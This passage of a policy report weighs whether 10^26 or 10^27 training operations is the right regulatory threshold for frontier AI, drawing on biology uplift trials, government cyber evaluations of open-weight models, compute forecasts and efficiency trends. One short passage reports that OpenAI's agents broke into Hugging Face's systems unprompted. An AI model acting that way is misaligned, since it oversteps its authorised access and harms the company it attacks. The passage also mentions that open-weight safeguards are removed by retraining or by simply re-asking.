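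A classification of this kind is evidence about what the developer could not rule out. Anthropic also ran its own trial, in which people with Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high on planning how to acquire a biological weapon as people with only the internet. The trial by Hong and colleagues is the closest thing to a laboratory test of these judgments. It gave beginners Claude Opus 4 and, in the last two weeks, GPT-5, both without their safety filters. It found no significant uplift, but this does not prove the companies wrong, because of the sample size problems already described. Developers also had commercial and reputational motives that could have led them to classify a model too high or too low.

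Even so, the classifications weaken the argument for exempting these models. As Heim and Koessler argue, a regulator who chose 10^26 had to believe that no model below it had concerning capabilities. In 2024 the regulator could base that belief on the developers' own tests. But in August 2025 OpenAI was not willing to rule out such capabilities in GPT-5. If GPT-5 was below the threshold, a law that starts at 10^26 would not have required the safeguards that OpenAI applied voluntarily.

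### Open-weight models

OpenAI and Anthropic can filter requests to their models, ban users and withdraw a model from sale. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control over downloaded copies, and anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The same capability is therefore more dangerous in an open-weight model, so a high threshold is hardest to defend for these models.

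The leading Chinese open-weight models of 2025 and early 2026 used far fewer than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates 4.0 × 10^24 operations for the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, 4.2 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.4 × 10^24 for Z.ai's GLM-4.7, and 5.8 × 10^24 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Even if the true figures were ten times higher, all four would be below the American threshold. The estimates are also below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

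Despite their low training compute, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 are roughly as capable as Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 146 and Kimi K2.5 scores 148, compared with 143 for Claude Opus 4 and 147 for Grok 4. The margins of error overlap, so the order means little. In December 2025, anyone could download a model about as capable overall as Claude Opus 4, which had led Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards seven months earlier. However, the index does not measure help with weapons, and the laboratory trial suggests that good test scores overstate how much a model helps a beginner.

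The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well leading models can carry them out. In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. One part used 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. The tasks ranged from ones a technically minded non-specialist could solve to ones that normally require more than ten years' experience.

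GLM-5.2 did about as well on these tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated the model as having High cyber capability, again as a precaution. By June, anyone could download GLM-5.2, which had similar skills on short tasks.

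Long attacks were harder for the open-weight models. AISI also tested models on simulated company networks, including one with about 20 computers and a 32-step attack that it estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled, finishing about level with Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not at the cyber frontier even when it was new. The simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real, well-defended company would be a harder target.

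From these comparisons, AISI found that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it did not adapt its methods to get the most out of them. Their safeguards hardly affected the tests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, the testers asked again. A full attempt on a simulated network cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

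Other evaluations of GLM-5.2 reached similar conclusions. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, concluded that it was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks when it was released, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, places it in a similar range to Claude Opus 4.6 but finds it less reliable. In one set of long attack scenarios, it often got through the early stages but did not complete any of the challenges.

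Later open-weight models have improved but still trail the best closed models. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, and that its safeguards did not stop it from developing attacks. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capability.

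These results count against a threshold of 10^26 only if the models were trained with less compute than that, and their training compute is less certain. Their predecessors provide a rough guide. To reach 10^26, GLM-5.2 would have needed 23 times as much training compute as GLM-4.7, which came out about six months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro would have needed 24 times as much as DeepSeek-V3.2, and Kimi K3 17 times as much as Kimi K2.5. Jumps of that size within several months are possible but unlikely. An increase of only about two and a half times would bring any of the three above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so a regulator could not assume that they were below it.

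### Harm so far

Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric AI Governance*, argue that some of the largest models were already good enough for harmful activities, yet all were below the American threshold. They estimate that GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 were above the EU's threshold of 10^25, but Claude 2 was not. They also point out that small specialised models can beat large ones at sensitive tasks. For example, a model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7 on a test of picking out objects in images, a skill with military uses such as targeting, while a general model almost 18 times larger scored 73.4.

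These examples show that people can do harm with models far below 10^26, which few supporters of the threshold would deny, but they do not show a risk of catastrophe. Gupta and colleagues themselves say that any discussion of AI harm must consider what a model adds to existing tools such as search engines. Raman and colleagues regard misinformation as a severe effect of models already in use, but "arguably" not yet an intolerable one.

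None of these works reports harm on the scale of California's definition of catastrophic risk. For ordinary cybercrime, Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked American adults in June and September 2026 whether they had experienced cyber incidents, and found no detectable increase. The poll covers the summer in which GLM-5.2 became available, but it would miss an attack on a company or power grid that respondents didn't know about. Three months may also be too short for criminals to adopt a new tool.

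The lack of a biological catastrophe is even weaker evidence of safety, because such attacks were extremely rare before chatbots existed. Mouton and colleagues found only 36 attacks with biological weapons among nearly 210,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, with a median death toll of zero. If AI had doubled the rate in 2024, the expected number would have risen from less than one attack a year to about one and a half, an increase too small to distinguish from chance within a few years.

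The best-documented damage by an AI system in 2026 came from OpenAI's agents, which compromised Hugging Face's systems. The incident shows that models can break into real companies without anyone asking them to. But OpenAI has not published the models' training compute, so the incident supports regulating frontier models more clearly than it supports a lower threshold.

### Compute and danger side by side

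The table below pairs each finding on dangerous capability with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Where a model's own figure is not established, the table gives the estimate for a predecessor, if there is one.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to 10^26 | Finding | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two unnamed chatbots (2023) | Unknown | Below, judging by date | No significant effect on attack plans (Mouton and colleagues) | Measured capability |
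| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25, moderately uncertain | Below | Small gains on written biology tasks, not significant (OpenAI) | Measured capability |
| Mixture of models (mid-2025) | 5.0–6.6 × 10^25 for three of them; others uncertain or unknown | Mixed | 5.2% completed the core laboratory tasks, against 6.6% without AI (Hong and colleagues) | Measured capability |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 1.5 × 10^26, speculative; range 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 | Either side | Anthropic could not rule out serious help with weapons; its own trial found much higher scores on planning | Precautionary classification and measured capability |
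| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry | Precautionary classification |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6.6 × 10^25, speculative | Probably below | OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry | Precautionary classification |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | Not established; DeepSeek-V3.2 used 4.2 × 10^24 | Probably below | Matched Claude Opus 4.5 on short cyber tasks (AISI) | Measured capability |
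| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Not established; GLM-4.7 used 4.4 × 10^24 | Probably below | Matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks, stalled on long ones (AISI) | Measured capability |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Not established; Kimi K2.5 used 5.8 × 10^24 | Probably below | Better than GLM-5.2 at exploiting browser flaws, far behind US leaders (The Decoder) | Measured capability |

No row in the table shows a model that was firmly below 10^26 and had a demonstrated ability to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of the high threshold can also point out that the two 2024 studies and the laboratory trial found no significant effect on their main measures. Anthropic's trial did find a large gain in planning, but Claude Opus 4 may have been above the threshold. The supporters' premise was reasonable for the models of 2023 and 2024, and nothing since has refuted it.

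The premise looks much weaker from mid-2025 onward. OpenAI would not rule out that GPT-5 could help a novice cause severe biological harm. A year later, open-weight models that were probably below the threshold could do short hacking tasks as well as a closed model that OpenAI had classified as High. These results do not prove that models below 10^26 are catastrophically dangerous, but a regulator who exempts them needs evidence that they are safe, and the available tests no longer provide it for cyberattacks.

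The same evidence weakens the case for lowering the threshold to 10^25. That threshold would have covered GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, whose developers had already applied safeguards. By Epoch AI's estimates, it would have missed DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download and modify. MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10^24 would have prohibited training all four, but with the much greater drawbacks described earlier. A regulator concerned mainly with open-weight models would therefore need either a very low threshold or the power to designate individual models after testing, as the European Commission can.

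### Measurements that would settle the matter

Training compute is the easiest missing measurement to supply. If OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai and DeepSeek published the total for each model they tested or released, most of the "probably" entries in the table could be made definite. Developers of closed models could give the figure to a regulator in confidence. For open-weight models, the published files already show the number of active parameters, so outsiders would need only the number of training tokens to calculate the pre-training total.

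The biology question needs a larger trial, with one model whose compute is known to be below 10^26. If 6.6% of people succeed with the internet alone, as in 2025, then by a standard calculation a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Easier tasks or a longer trial would raise the success rate and reduce the number needed. The trial should also include a group with some biological training, since beginners struggled to recognise the models' mistakes.

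Testers of open-weight models would have to do what a determined attacker would do, which means training the model to stop refusing, giving it good tools, and running it against networks with active defenders. If a model below 10^26 operations failed to complete long attacks under those conditions, the exemption would be much easier to defend. If it succeeded, or if a larger trial found that such a model doubled beginners' success, the claim that danger begins above 10^26 would be false. Testers would need to repeat any test that gave a reassuring result as post-training improved.

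Actual harm is the hardest to match with compute, because victims seldom know which model an attacker used. California requires incident reports only for models above the threshold, so regulators cannot learn from them whether models below it are causing serious harm. If developers and cybersecurity companies also reported serious incidents involving smaller models, and named the model where they could identify it, regulators would have a way to find out.

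## How long a fixed number stays above the frontier

The meaning of a threshold such as 10^26 operations changes every year, even if the law stays the same. Developers keep using more compute for their largest models, so the frontier eventually passes the threshold. They also learn to get the same performance from fewer operations, so newer models just below the threshold are more capable than older ones.

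### Crossing dates

If the largest training run uses F operations today and that figure grows by a factor of g each year, it reaches a threshold T after this many years:

t = ln(T / F) / ln(g)

In May 2025 Epoch AI extrapolated growth in training compute of 4.6 times a year. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2 × 10^25 operations. If training compute grew 4 to 5 times a year from that point, it would reach 10^26 operations in 1.0 to 1.2 years and 10^27 in 2.4 to 2.8 years.

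| Threshold | At 5 times a year | At 4 times a year | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | March 2024 | May 2024 | Grok 3 crossed in February 2025 |
| 10^27 | August 2025 | January 2026 | No confirmed crossing by December 2026 |

Grok 3 came nine to eleven months later than the formula predicts. *Compute-intensive models*, a database table from March 2025, puts Grok 3's training compute at 4.6 × 10^26 operations, based partly on how long xAI trained it on a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips. That is about 22 times GPT-4's compute in just under two years, or almost exactly five times a year. The frontier had therefore returned to its trend, but in one large step, because no model on Epoch AI's list between those two releases exceeded the 5 × 10^25 operations of Google's Gemini Ultra. A growth rate can predict when a model will cross a threshold to within about a year, which is a large error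 when the 10^26 threshold stayed above every deployed model for only 16 months after the executive order.

### Has any run passed 10^27?

By the autumn of 2025, probably no model had been trained with 10^27 operations. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer that a run of that size would need at least 200,000 GPUs, the chips used for training, and that he expected no pre-training run that large until 2027. OpenAI would have had to commit around half its chips to such a run for three months. Some people thought xAI had already reached 10^27, but Transformer called that claim dubious.

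Developers were also choosing smaller training runs because they could improve models more cheaply through post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argued that this was temporary and that training compute would grow again with OpenAI's next major model.

The evidence from 2026 is stronger but indirect. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculated, based on Anthropic's total chip supply, that training the model took around 10^27 operations. *My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong post, makes a similar calculation for Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud. It assumes that each company used 300 megawatts of computing, equivalent to about 200,000 H100s, for one training run. Three months at 40% of the chips' rated speed for 8-bit numbers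 would then give 1.3 × 10^27 operations.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives no compute figure for the model, but OpenAI and its supplier, Nvidia, have disclosed roughly how many GPUs were used to train it. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts the training time at 90 to 120 days but gives no source for the figure.

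If that duration is right, each of 100,000 chips would have had to sustain between 960 and 1,290 trillion operations per second for the run to reach 10^27. Nvidia rates the Blackwell chips that Huang named at about 2,500 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, so this would be 39–51% of their maximum. Large runs typically reach 30–50%, which puts Astra near the threshold, either above or below it. If OpenAI did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chips are twice as fast, the run probably exceeded 10^27. Infobae's cost estimate of $500 million to $1 billion doesn't help determine whether it did, because the estimate comes from multiplying the same numbers of chips and days by an hourly price.

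At least one model released in 2026 has therefore probably passed 10^27, especially if the count includes reinforcement learning, as California's does. But these calculations all start from the supply of chips and rely on assumptions about how a developer used them, so they do not independently confirm one another. Epoch AI does not appear to have published a training-compute estimate for Mythos, Astra or the newest closed models. *Our latest work* lists its November 2026 evaluation of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on its capabilities index, but no headline from that autumn mentions an estimate of their compute.

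### What a tenfold increase buys

Even if Astra did use 10^27 operations, frontier training compute has grown more slowly since GPT-4 than the trend of 4 to 5 times a year. That trend would have produced a run of 3.5 to 8 × 10^27 operations by December 2026. A run of 10^27 in September 2026 corresponds to growth of about 3.1 times a year.

There are reasons to expect slower growth to continue. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* reports Epoch AI's breakdown of past growth into more chips per cluster (1.7 times a year), longer training runs (1.5 times) and faster chips (1.4 times). Epoch AI considers runs beyond about nine months uneconomic, so they cannot keep getting longer. Without that factor, growth would be 2.4 times a year, close to the rate for the industry as a whole. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since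 2024.

A few developers can still increase their compute faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Infobae reports that Nvidia expects OpenAI's next model to need 400,000 GPUs, but gives no date. With the same chips and training time as Astra, that many GPUs would increase training compute another fourfold.

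The table shows how long the frontier takes to grow tenfold, which is also the extra time lawmakers would gain by raising a threshold from 10^26 to 10^27.

| Growth of the largest run | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|
| 5 times a year | 17 months |
| 4 times a year | 20 months |
| 3 times a year | 25 months |
| 2.5 times a year | 30 months |

To stay above the frontier for a decade, a threshold would have to be thousands of times higher than the compute used in any existing run, even at the slowest of these rates. A law with that threshold would have no effect for years.

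### How many models each number covers

Once the frontier passes a threshold, the number of models above it grows quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts this growth to 2028. The paper, published in April 2025, cited estimates of 2 publicly available models above 10^26 operations and about 30 above 10^25.

Their method starts from the total compute available for AI and divides it among models of different sizes:

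1. They project growth in total AI compute of 4.1 times a year, a weighted average of one forecast of 3.4 and a historical rate of 6.3.
2. They assume that developers use 40% of that compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. They let the largest model take between about 5% and 50% of the year's training compute.
4. They distribute training compute by size according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of it.

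They then ran the simulation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

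Kumar and Manning tested the model on the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within its intervals. They had fitted the model to data that included those years, though, so the test is weaker support for it. Their database includes only notable models, such as those that set a record or have more than a million users. This leaves out many smaller models but matters little near the frontier. Epoch AI counted at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23 operations in 2025, of which only 156 were notable.

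Epoch AI's forecast uses different inputs, including investment in the largest cluster and the number of developers near the frontier. Epoch AI projects around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. By 2030, the median projection is 235 models, and the conservative one is 61, even though it assumes that investment stops growing and only three models a year come within a factor of ten of the largest.

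Actual counts are hard to compare with these forecasts. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25, which runs to about the middle of 2025, has 33 entries, plus 22 more models that it could not rule out. This is consistent with Kumar and Manning's forecast of 45 by the end of the year. At least three models released in 2025 have central estimates above 10^26: Grok 3, Grok 4 and, speculatively, Claude Opus 4. Three is the bottom of the forecast interval, but the true number may be higher, since Epoch AI gives no figure for models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3.

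No later full count seems to be available to test the median forecasts for the end of 2026. The forecast of two models above 10^27 operations is plausible given the calculations for Mythos and Astra. The forecast of 24 models above 10^26 could be several times too high, and nobody outside the companies would be able to show it.

The forecasts also count models differently from any law. Epoch AI counts a base model and its post-trained versions as one model, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are a single entry. California requires a new report for a substantially modified version, which could make the legal count higher. The legal count could also be lower, because some models are available only in China and the EU may not treat video generators as general-purpose models.

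### Companies and costs

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in 2024 that the EU would have to regulate far more companies and systems than it expected when drafting the AI Act. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, he estimated that a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $10.4 million on H100 chips and a run of 10^26 about $104 million, including a 50% allowance for failures and bugs. He argued that very few companies had spent $100 million on one run, but many had spent more than $10 million.

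Clark was right about the difference between the two thresholds. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from 12 developers, including Mistral in France, Aramco in Saudi Arabia and at least four companies that have little in common with OpenAI or Google, such as Inflection and Huawei. Only two of the 12, xAI and Anthropic, had a model whose central compute estimate was above 10^26 operations, and Anthropic's model could have used less than that.

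It is harder to say whether the EU was surprised, because it does not seem to have published how many developers it expected. In the data Kumar and Manning used, four models were above 10^25 at the end of 2023, so the number had grown about eightfold by mid-2025. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 because 10^25 would cover too many models, which suggests that the Commission's advisers shared Clark's concern. But 12 developers, some of which do not sell in Europe, is still a manageable number for a regulator. The prediction was right in direction but probably overstated in size, at least by mid-2025.

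The number of companies grows more slowly than the number of models because the same developers keep releasing new ones. If the ratio of models to companies on Epoch AI's list stayed the same, the 81 models forecast above 10^26 by the end of 2028 would come from about 30 companies. The actual number would probably be lower. Under the American laws, the heavier duties would apply to many of those companies only if they also met a revenue test.

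No credible estimate of the compliance cost per developer seems to exist for any of these laws, which weakens both sides' arguments about burden. The cost matters more at lower thresholds. If compliance cost $1 million per model, it would add about 10% to Clark's price for a 10^25 run, 1% at 10^26 and 0.1% at 10^27. That would be no reason to raise the American threshold, though a cost of $20 million might be.

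These percentages would rise if compute became cheaper. Heffernan cites an Epoch AI estimate that AI chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, a 10^26 run would cost less than a third as much after three years, and a fixed threshold would gradually cover smaller companies. Rental prices have not followed this pattern so far. Renting an H100 cost more per hour in August 2026 than in January.

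### The same performance from less compute

All of this is an argument for raising the threshold. Improvements in algorithmic efficiency are an argument for lowering it. The usual figure is a gain of about 3 times a year, from Epoch AI's research on language models released between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a level of performance that took C operations at the start takes this many after t years:

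C(t) = C / 3^t

Three years of such gains would cut the compute required by a factor of 27, so training that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 in October 2026, less than half the EU's threshold of 10^25.

Epoch AI's uncertainty range runs from slightly under 2 times a year to slightly over 5. The table below repeats the calculation for several rates. The rate of 10 illustrates what faster progress since 2023 would mean.

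| Efficiency gain per year | Needed in October 2026 for what took 10^26 in October 2023 | Needed for what took 10^27 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^25 |
| 5 times | 8 × 10^23 | 8 × 10^24 |
| 10 times | 10^23 | 10^24 |

If training methods have become 3 times as efficient each year, a developer could now match what a run of 10^27 operations would have achieved with the methods of late 2023 while staying well below California's threshold. The developer would still need more than 10^26 operations only at the slowest rate of improvement.

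The rate since 2023 is unknown. In the forum discussion *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, someone who co-wrote a paper that tried to explain Epoch AI's estimates notes that both studies stop in the first half of 2023. They leave out reinforcement learning and newer methods such as the Muon optimizer, which changes how training adjusts a model's parameters. These methods could make the current rate higher than 3, but an average from 2012 to 2023 cannot show by how much.

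Comparisons between recent models suggest much faster gains, but they are easy to misread. DeepSeek-V3.2, released seven months after Claude Opus 4, scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's capabilities index with about a thirty-sixth of Claude Opus 4's estimated compute. With efficiency gains of 3 times a year, the compute required should fall by only about half in seven months. But the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, and the ratio is probably between 12 and 48. The two models also come from different developers. If Anthropic's methods or priorities made Claude Opus 4 use more compute than its score required, part of the gap existed before those seven months. DeepSeek could also learn from what other companies had published.

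Better data on compute efficiency may become available. In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure of how badly its base models predict a held-out set of text, and Microsoft reported a figure for one of its own models on the same text. An employee of the evaluation institute METR, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed this partly because gains in compute efficiency seem to account for much of the recent acceleration in AI research. If developers published training compute alongside these scores, outsiders could directly calculate efficiency gains from pre-training, but not improvements from post-training.

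### Why the two trends call for opposite changes

A threshold has to rise as fast as the largest training run to stay just above the frontier, but fall as fast as algorithms improve to stay at one level of capability. If the threshold starts at 10^26 operations in October 2023, the largest training run grows by a factor of 4 to 5 each year, and algorithmic efficiency triples each year, then by October 2026 the threshold would need to be between 6 × 10^27 and 1.3 × 10^28 to stay above the frontier, but 3.7 × 10^24 to stay at the same level of capability. These figures differ by a factor of 1,700 to 3,400, and the gap grows by a factor of 12 to 15 each year.

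Slower growth reduces the gap, but even if the frontier only tripled each year, the two thresholds would still differ by a factor of more than 700 after three years.

These rates also explain why 10^26 lost both of its original roles at almost the same time. Grok 3 passed it in February 2025. By about the end of March, at the usual rate of efficiency gains, a training run the size of GPT-4's could have matched what 10^26 operations would have achieved when President Biden signed the order.

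The second calculation shows only how much compute it takes to reach the same capability. Reassuring test results or better defences could still justify leaving the threshold unchanged.

### Ways to update the threshold

Lawmakers can respond to these trends in four main ways.

| Method | What it covers | Predictability for developers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | At 10^26, a median of 24 models by the end of 2026 and 81 by the end of 2028 | High | Covers more and more old models while smaller ones become more capable |
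| Periodic revision | Whatever officials decide at each review | High between reviews | Both trends move a long way before the next review |
| Formula that lowers the number | Models at roughly the same level of capability | High, once the law states the rate | Errors in the rate accumulate; eventually reaches small developers |
| Frontier-connected threshold | At one tenth of the largest run, a median of 14 to 16 new models a year | Low | Depends on knowing the largest run; older levels of capability drop out |

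A fixed number is the easiest threshold to follow because a developer planning a training run can calculate years in advance whether the law will apply. The burden falls mainly on the regulator, whose caseload grows every year. Kumar and Manning suggest that governments could respond by hiring more staff and reducing the duties for less risky models, or by excluding some models altogether.

Californian, EU and proposed federal law all provide for periodic revision in some form, but how well it works depends on how often it happens. The FRONTIER Act would allow two years between reviews, during which the largest training run could grow 16- to 25-fold and the compute needed for a given capability could fall ninefold. With annual reviews, the largest run could grow four- or fivefold and the compute needed could fall threefold before the next review. Unlike a formula, reviews could use test results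 and incident reports as well as trends. However, companies can lobby to influence them, and the revised number may arrive late. A change during a long training run could also disrupt a developer's plans, but the law could avoid this by applying the threshold in force when training began.

A formula could lower the threshold automatically. If it divided the threshold by three each year, starting from 10^26 in October 2023, the threshold would be 1.1 × 10^25 in October 2025 and 4 × 10^23 in October 2028. Training with 4 × 10^23 operations costs less than $1 million at the rental prices used earlier, so the law would by then apply to many universities and small companies. After three years, the threshold would also be 4.6 times too high if efficiency had improved fivefold a year, or 3.4 times too low if it had only doubled each year.

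The formula's rate strongly affects whether it covers the leading Chinese open-weight models at release. DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5 used between 4.0 and 5.8 × 10^24 operations. A formula with a rate of 3 would have missed all four at release, because the threshold was still around 10^25 when the last of them came out. The threshold would have fallen just below all four models' operation counts by October 2026, but by then anyone could have downloaded copies. At a rate of 5, the formula would have covered all except DeepSeek-R1 at release.

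A frontier-connected threshold moves with the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning give the example of a rule that sets the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest existing run and keeps it there for three months. They forecast that this rule would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models in each year from 2025 to 2028, with 90% intervals that together range from 6 to 35. A threshold at about a third of the largest run would cover 6 to 8 a year.

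The count of 81 models above 10^26 is a running total, so these annual figures are not directly comparable with it. Subtracting each year's median from the next year's gives roughly 17 new models above 10^26 in 2026, 23 in 2027 and 34 in 2028. The frontier-connected rule would therefore cover about as many new models as the 10^26 threshold in 2026, and fewer than half as many in 2028. If the largest run is now about 10^27 operations, a tenth of it is 10^26, so the two rules may be nearly identical in 2026.

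Setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest run would keep the caseload stable, but a developer's duties would depend on how much compute its largest rival had used, which the rival rarely publishes. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 and would cover GPT-5. With a run of 2 × 10^27, it would be 2 × 10^26 and would exempt GPT-5 and probably Claude Opus 4. A single company could raise the threshold for everyone by training one very large model, or by overstating the compute it used. Regulators could prevent overstatement by requiring confidential reports and checking them, but the threshold they announced would reveal the largest developer's compute.

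Kumar and Manning note that a frontier-connected threshold makes more sense if danger comes from being ahead of other models than if it comes from the absolute amount of compute. Some cyberattacks support using such a threshold, since an attacker with a model two years behind the frontier may face defenders with much better ones. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, because a better model does not protect people from a pathogen that an older one helped to make.

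### Observations that would favour 10^27

Mythos or Astra may already have been trained with more than 10^27 operations, which would make that threshold too low for anyone who wants it to stay above deployed models. For everyone else, the case for a 10^27 threshold depends on evidence about the models between 10^26 and 10^27 and about the cost of covering them.

Reassuring test results for those models would be the strongest evidence, but they would go out of date. If efficiency tripled every year, then after about two years a new model trained with 10^26 operations would be as capable as a current one trained with 10^27. Tests that cleared today's models up to 10^27 would then support an exemption only up to 10^26. A regulator who raised the threshold would have to keep repeating the tests on newer models.

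An unmanageable caseload would be another reason to raise the threshold. Erben and colleagues wanted regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, the number of new models above 10^26 first exceeds 20 in 2027, and a threshold of 10^27 would cover about 17 in 2028. If actual releases matched the forecast, and most models between the two thresholds were unremarkable and came from companies well behind the frontier, raising the threshold would let the regulator examine the dangerous models more thoroughly. If the count stayed near the low end of the forecast, as it appeared to in 2025, raising it would achieve little.

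Evidence on costs could support the same conclusion, but only if it showed that companies training models just above 10^26 operations were small, or that compliance took a substantial share of what they spent on training. California's law has been in force since January 2026, so developers and the state could already collect this evidence.

A single dangerous model trained with between 10^26 and 10^27 operations would outweigh all these considerations. Astra may be such a model, if OpenAI trained it with fewer than 10^27 operations.

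## Whether training compute is the right trigger

The choice between 10^26 and 10^27 matters only if training compute is worth measuring. Some critics object to any fixed number of operations, and others would regulate companies or dangerous capabilities instead, but few would ignore compute altogether.

### Hooker's objections

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) describes the relationship between compute and risk as highly uncertain and rapidly changing. Its main evidence is that small models have improved. On a public leaderboard of open models, the average best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 38.6% to 77.2% in two years. Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. Hooker attributes these gains to better training data,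 better post-training and additions such as search tools, which need little or no extra training compute.

However, these comparisons rank models by parameters, and a small model can use more training compute than a large one. Qwen3-8B took about five times as many operations to train as GPT-3, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. Some of Hooker's examples still hold when models are compared by compute. Llama 3 8B, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, outperformed Falcon 180B, which was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens but used about five times as much compute. Llama 3 also came out later, so its better performance partly reflects improved methods. Such improvements are a reason to revise a threshold, but not necessarily to stop counting operations.

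Hooker's argument about prediction is harder to answer. Scaling laws forecast loss, but a regulator needs to know when a particular dangerous ability will appear. She reports that coding performance has scaled fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have scaled erratically. Many of the curves are fitted to fewer than 100 models, and a regulator has to extrapolate them much further than a developer planning its next training run. She concludes that there is limited scientific support for using an exact amount of compute alone to sort models by risk.

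The executive order's lower threshold for biological models, 10^23 operations, shows the difficulty of using training compute as a trigger. Hooker points out that the protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded that threshold sixfold without appearing much riskier than earlier models. A developer could also have avoided the threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data, because the order covered only models trained primarily on such data.

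A count of operations also does not show whether a developer trained a model to refuse dangerous requests, so two models with the same count can present different risks. This objection is weaker for open-weight models, because users can undo that training.

Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically, much as the EU's poverty line stays at 60% of median income. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures, including tests for the risks that worry them, and examine the top 5–10%. She would still allow compute as one of the measures if the law specified how to count it. The top 5–10% of the models that Epoch AI counted above 10^23 operations in 2025 would be 16 to 32 models, a manageable number.

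This rule would always cover some models already in use, which addresses her complaint that lawmakers had neglected such models. But because a percentile does not measure danger, the rule would exempt models in the middle of the ranking even if they became able to help someone make a weapon.

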